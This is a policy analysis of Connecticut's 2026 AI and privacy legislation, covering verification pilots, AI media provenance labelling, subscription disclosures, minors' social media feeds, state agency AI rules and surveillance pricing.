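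Connecticut's decision to require less of developers is easier to defend on publication than on enforcement. Its residents can already read what companies publish to comply with California's law, and a third version of the same document would add little. But they depend on the other two states' laws remaining in force, and both are obvious targets for a federal statute that overrides state rules on AI development. A whistleblower rule has a somewhat better chance of surviving such a statute because it governs how a company treats its staff.

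### A trial of private safety checks

From July 2027, Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection must run a pilot programme in which up to five private "independent verification organisations" check AI models against standards for preventing injury, property damage, privacy violations and other harms. Developers don't have to take part. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the group Fathom, had asked legislators to include such organisations, and the Senate added the pilot when it removed a "safe harbor" programme from the bill.

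Each organisation proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The department must then agree minimum standards with the organisation. Developers might still choose whichever organisation demands the least, much as banks once shopped for favourable credit ratings. The department can expel an organisation if a model it verified causes the harm the organisation was supposed to prevent and this reveals a serious flaw in its methods.

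Developers get a modest benefit from verification. A company sued for injury or property damage can show the court its verification, but only for the risks that the verification covered. It can't use the verification against the attorney general. A company is supposed to lose the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled its inspector or ignored a correction. The pilot ends in June 2030, and the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, when at most 18 months of results will be available.

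### Marking AI-made images, audio and video

The labelling rule in section 15 covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use for personal purposes and that has more than a million monthly users. The Act doesn't specify whether those users must be in Connecticut, but the rule would cover very few systems if they had to be. The rule applies to images, audio and video but not text, so a producer doesn't have to label a fake news article written by its chatbot.

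Providers must include "provenance data", which describes a file's origin and any changes to it, so that a consumer can assess whether the provider's system made or materially altered the content. The Act mentions a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Under that standard, software attaches a signed record to the file. If someone later changes the content, a program that reads the record can detect that the signature no longer matches.

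A screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites strip such data from uploaded files. The Act therefore requires providers to make the data difficult to remove or tamper with. To do this, they might also hide a watermark in the image itself. Both duties apply only as far as is commercially and technically reasonable.

Minor edits, such as changing the brightness, resizing a picture or removing background noise from a recording, don't trigger the rule. Cropping is also exempt, but only if it doesn't significantly change what people take the content to mean, so cropping a weapon out of a photograph might need a mark. The Act also exempts video games, sales between businesses, and systems used only to sharpen or compress files. Hospitals had asked for an exception for medical scans, and the exemption for business sales probably gives them one.

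The mark does not have to include information about an identifiable person, so it can show that a video of a politician came from an AI system without revealing who made it. This protects ordinary users but makes the mark less useful for tracing a fraudster.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told legislators that requiring watermarks was premature because the technology was still changing. The duty is tied to what is reasonable, so it can change with the technology, which partly answers this objection. A more basic problem is that people who want to deceive others can use a small provider or run a modified model on their own computer. Their videos may then lack the mark that honest users' content carries, and viewers could wrongly take its absence as proof that a video is real.

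Section 15 also doesn't require social networks to keep the data or show it to anyone. By 1 February 2027, a working group that the Act created must propose legislation requiring platforms to signal when they display AI-made content. For now, a viewer mostly has to download a file and check it, which few people will do.

### What a subscriber must learn before paying

Section 1 bars a company from starting or renewing a consumer's paid AI subscription until it has given her written notice of the key terms and she has accepted them in writing. The notice must state any limits on the quantity or quality of the service, including limits the company may impose because of her conduct, and whether the company can reduce or remove features at its discretion.

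A company selling a chatbot subscription can still cap messages, switch heavy users to a weaker model and suspend people who break its rules, but it now has to tell customers this before they pay. A sentence reserving the right to reduce any feature at any time might satisfy the Act, even though it would tell customers almost nothing.

At renewal, the company has to disclose only limits and powers that are new or have changed. Read literally, the section might still require new written acceptance every time a monthly plan renews, so a customer who ignored an email would lose her subscription. A company could argue that her original acceptance is enough when nothing has changed, which is the more practical reading. If the terms do change, the company apparently needs her agreement before it can charge her again.

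The definition of AI technology includes any product that "uses or incorporates" AI, so it probably covers a paid music service that recommends songs. Marmor and colleagues found no similar law specific to AI in other states, but several regulate automatic renewals. The law doesn't expressly require the notice to explain how the company uses a subscriber's data, although some of the bill's supporters had understood that it would.

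### Social media feeds for minors from 2028

From 1 January 2028, a platform may not show a personalised feed of other users' posts until it has used reasonable methods to determine that the user is an adult, or has a parent's consent. It can still show minors search results and posts from accounts they have chosen to follow. If its checks are inconclusive, it must presume that the user is an adult unless it learns otherwise. Colorado's draft chatbot rules take the opposite approach to inconclusive checks.

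Even with consent, the default settings limit a minor to one hour a day of the personalised feed. They also stop strangers from messaging the minor, hide content that breaks the platform's standards, and block notifications about the feed between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Parents can change the time limits.

The platform must also show a mental health warning from the Surgeon General. The warning covers at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds the first time someone opens the app each day, and users can't dismiss it early. A smaller version appears after three hours of use and every hour after that. The platform must show the warnings to anyone it hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult, which gives it a reason to check everyone's age.

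Each platform must publish figures every year on parental consent, default settings and time spent. The first set is due by 1 March 2028 for the "preceding calendar year", so it would cover 2027, before any of the consent rules or default settings applied.

Courts may block some of this before it takes effect. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that judges recently stopped enforcement of a similar one-hour limit in Virginia and of a law on social media warnings in Colorado. It also notes that people can sue over violations of this section, but not over violations of the Act's other consumer rules. Private plaintiffs under the state's unfair trade practices statute must show that they lost money or property, though, and a parent may find this hard if the app was free.

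### State agencies, the sandbox and training

Connecticut imposes stricter rules on its own agencies than on private businesses. Since October 2026, an agency must follow standards from two central departments when it uses AI to deliver public benefits or in ways that materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare. When it buys an AI system, it must complete an impact assessment and publish it at least 60 days before using the system. Senator Maroney's earlier bills would have required this kind of assessment from employers and lenders. The duty to assess seems to apply only to systems an agency acquires, so it may not cover tools built by the agency's own staff.

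The state must also publish an annual inventory of its AI systems. Starting with the edition due on 31 December 2026, each entry should include the system's known risks and whether it can access personal information.

The Act orders a plan for an AI regulatory sandbox, which would let companies test products under lighter rules for a limited time. It does not create the sandbox, although the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) states that the bill "establishes an AI regulatory sandbox program". Work on the plan begins in July 2027, and the state's economic development commissioner must recommend legislation by January 2028, which legislators would then have to pass. Utah, Texas and Delaware already have sandboxes, and Connecticut's commissioner must explore whether states could recognise each other's.

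Much of the rest of the Act concerns training. Charter Oak State College, a public online college, must have a Connecticut AI Academy by the end of 2026, with courses for teenagers, teachers, workers and small businesses. From January, the Labor Department must mention the academy to everyone who claims unemployment benefits. The college's provost, David Ferreira, cited an estimate that AI would affect 145,000 jobs in the state within one to three years. Public schools must now teach about AI as part of computer science.

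The attorney general must work with a nonprofit to appoint a technology fellow, who will help the office understand AI until the pilot ends in June 2029. This could matter for enforcement, though one fellow is a modest start for an office that enforces nearly all of the Act.

### Automated decisions and prices outside employment

Public Act 26-15 gives no rights to a tenant or borrower turned down by software. In Connecticut, they have to rely on the state privacy law, which lets people opt out of some automated decisions. Amendments in force since July 2026 extended that law to businesses handling the data of at least 35,000 consumers, according to Biometric Update's *Connecticut expands privacy law with facial recognition, age assurance rules*. The law therefore probably still doesn't cover a landlord with three flats, although he would have duties in Colorado.

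The same amendments require impact assessments for profiling (the automated evaluation of people from their personal data), as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* explains. Legislators passed the amendments in 2025, the same year senators cut impact assessments from Senate Bill 2. Part of the state's abandoned AI framework therefore became law through a privacy bill that attracted much less attention.

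An early version of Senate Bill 4 of 2026, a separate privacy law, would have gone further on hiring by letting rejected job applicants find out whether profiling had used data from third parties and correct that data. The Senate removed this provision (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026).

The bill introduced a ban on "surveillance pricing", which legislators rewrote twice in other bills during the same session. The final version bars shops and food delivery services from using data they have gathered about a customer to set a special price for her. For example, a supermarket app couldn't charge her $9 instead of $7 for medicine because her phone's location suggested she was in a hurry. Other businesses, such as hotels, may do this but must generally label the price online with "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Insurers and pricing based on credit reports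 are exempt, so the rules don't cover many of the prices that Colorado's law treats as consequential.

EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) calls the law stronger than Maryland's, the only earlier one. The Connecticut law's main weakness is its exception for discounts. A shop could set a high public price, offer most customers different personal discounts, and charge the full price to those it expects to pay it anyway. Consumer Reports wants legislators to tighten this exception and let customers sue. Consumer Reports and the retail property association ICSC give the starting date as 1 July 2027, while the Future of Privacy Forum gives 1 February 2027.

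Senate Bill 4 also requires data brokers, companies that sell personal information, to register with the state from January 2027. By July 2028 the state must offer a single form through which residents can ask registered brokers to delete their data. But the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) exempted credit bureaus and other consumer reporting agencies when they do work that federal law already regulates. So a tenant whose screening report wrongly lists someone else's eviction can't use the form to remove it.
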